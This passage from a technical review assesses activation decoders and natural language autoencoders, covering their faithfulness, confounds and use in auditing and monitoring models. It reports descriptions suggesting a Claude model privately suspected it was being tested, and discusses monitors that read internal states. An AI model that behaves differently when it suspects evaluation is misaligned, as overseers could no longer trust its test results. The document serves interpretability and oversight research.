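A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of people who do not exist, with details such as a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. In one version, the details fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. A second version shuffled the details between people, and a third used invented names and details. The table gives the average accuracy over six details.

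| What the target had learned | What the decoder had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical biographies | none of them | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled biographies | none of them | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented names and details | none of them | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented names and details | the same biographies | – | 35% | 24% |
| None of the biographies | invented names and details | – | 37% | 27% |

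In the first row, a decoder can guess a person's country from the name. Shuffling removes that clue, and accuracy falls sharply. Li and colleagues also found that the answers about shuffled biographies matched the original, stereotypical details better than those the target had learned.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the decoders. A decoder trained on the biographies was about as accurate when the target had not been trained on them as when it had. A faithful decoder would have scored close to zero in the last row, because the target had no biographical details to decode. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the decoder had learned a set with at most ten possible answers per detail. But any answer that doesn't come from the target is wrong as a description of it, even when it matches the biography.

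The zeros in the third row are harder to interpret. The decoder may have failed to read the facts, or the vectors may not have contained them, because a model might retrieve someone's favourite food only when it needs it. In the extended version with at most ten answers per detail, a simple probe trained on the target's vectors averaged 25%, which suggests that the vectors contained some of the information but perhaps not much.

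These tests used models with eight billion parameters and decoders designed in 2024, and improved decoders might do better. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) accepts that text reconstruction makes such decoders hard to evaluate. It also finds faults in the LatentQA data and proposes using a better set of conversations, with vectors from several layers and positions.

These decoders also don't indicate how certain their answers are. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared ways of estimating this on models with a secret word. Asking the decoder to state its confidence as a number was useless. For free-text answers, the best guide was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. However, a decoder that always guesses the stereotype would also give consistent answers, so agreement doesn't show where an answer came from.

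### Rebuilding the vector from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the questions and answers with a different task. Their method trains a decoder $D$, which describes a vector in up to about 500 tokens, and an encoder $E$, which has to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target, but the encoder keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from. If $h$ is the vector and $z$ the description, training reduces the average squared error:

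$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - E(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim D(\cdot \mid h)$$

The encoder learns directly from its errors. The decoder writes several descriptions of each vector, and training favours those that lead to a better reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

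Here $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. Guessing $\bar{h}$ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. On three Claude models, the method scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is a stronger check than matching an annotation. A decoder that prints the usual phrase can match most gold instructions, but if it printed the same phrase for every vector, the encoder could do no better than predicting the average vector. The check would also penalise omissions like the one in the example with two girls. If some vectors for "Select: girl" contain "hamburger" and others contain "ball", the encoder can't recover the difference from the text. But the penalty may be tiny. If that difference made up 2% of the variance, a description could omit it and still score 0.98, even if the engine used it to choose the girl.

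The formula does not require the description to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some decoders began producing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the decoder on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each vector. They then penalised the decoder for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. The first stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The readable style therefore comes from imitation, much as LRTA's does, although the later training can change the content.

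Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for a private code between the decoder and the encoder. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the encoder relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

But the descriptions contained many false claims about the input text, and more training did not reduce the rate. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

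### Which part of the vector does the model use?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies the vector. The encoder is a copy of the target model's early layers, so a description that quoted the input would help it rebuild the vector while revealing nothing about what the vector does. Some descriptions do quote the input, but they can't copy all of it because the input texts in training were longer than the descriptions could be.

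To find out what a vector does, a researcher has to change it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, the description already mentioned "rabbit", which the model went on to use as its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, encoded both versions, and added the difference to the model's vector:

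$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = E(z_{\text{edited}}) - E(z_{\text{original}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the change worked only about half the time. Replacing the vector with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. A description may therefore fit a vector well at a layer where changing that vector does little.

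The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the added direction might simply have made the model more likely to write it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the difference made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation, that the model reacts to the added direction as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment supports a causal link between the vector and the answer on either interpretation, but it doesn't settle whether to call the state a belief.

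The same doubt applies to descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote down such a suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to reduce them, but this would also happen if the underlying state only tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting. Similarly, a module that detects colour can be mistaken for one that detects shape.

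*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing a model's vectors more accurately did not necessarily improve the reconstruction of its later behaviour.

### Newer tests against the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score well on their main evaluations, so those scores can't rule out guessing from the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for cases in which the target model itself can't answer well from the text. They gave Qwen3-8B either a text or descriptions of four to eight vectors from it, then asked for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 phrasings of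 the question.

This is the best reply to Li and colleagues, because a text-only copy of the target no longer does as well as the decoder. But the information was still in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text. The decoder also had training that ordinary Qwen lacked, which may have made it better at inferring this kind of information. Giving a copy of Qwen similar training on text, without vectors, would help show whether the decoder's advantage comes from the vectors or from the training.

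Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions show when a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which is closer to what a reader wants to learn from a trace. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They removed the mark to see whether it had changed Qwen's answer, and a judge tried to infer this from a description of the vector at the mark. Neither a better training recipe nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved the judge's results. With longer training, the descriptions scored lower on revealing how Qwen solved mathematics problems, although reconstruction kept improving.

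*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar failure on a broader test, in which a predictor had to work out whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of three tools for reading vectors, including a natural language autoencoder, made the predictor more accurate than it was with the transcript alone. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly named the cause in only 0.6%. The text often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the predictor had to guess whether one led to the other.

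### How developers use these decoders

Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders mainly to suggest explanations that its staff can check in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and they then found such examples. An unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than a decoder's "yes" to a question about Russian, because the question suggests the answer.

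In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model's training had included documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. With the autoencoder, the agent could identify the cause without seeing the training data. But the decoder began as a copy of the model, so it already contained information about the study, which is the confound that Li and colleagues warned about. This matters less for an audit, since the information still came from the model under investigation, but it is unclear how much of it was in the vectors.

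Using a decoder trained before the documents were added would be a cleaner test. This looks feasible because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders also work on lightly retrained versions of a model, with little loss in FVE. However, the information lost could include the new knowledge.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic wants monitoring tools that inspect a model's vectors directly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Autoencoders require too much computation to fill this role completely. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

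### What carries over to LRTA

The control decoder described earlier is LRTA's direct equivalent of the text-only control. The results with invented people apply less well to LRTA. Its decoder started from random weights and learned to write short instructions, so it has no large store of facts to answer from.

LRTA's decoder also learned from gold instructions, and was trained together with the rest of the system. Developers usually train a decoder for a language model afterwards, without changing the model, and have no gold text for what the model was computing. LRTA's phrases are therefore more likely to be right about the question than descriptions decoded from a language model's vectors are to be right about the model's input. But they are no more likely to be right about what the engine does with the vector.

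The effect of a rebuilt vector would be easier to test in LRTA, whose engine scores a fixed set of nodes at every step, than in a language model, where a researcher has to judge the effect from open-ended text. The FVE would also matter less in LRTA. A short phrase can't preserve every detail of an instruction vector, but a low FVE would be harmless if the engine still selected the same nodes.
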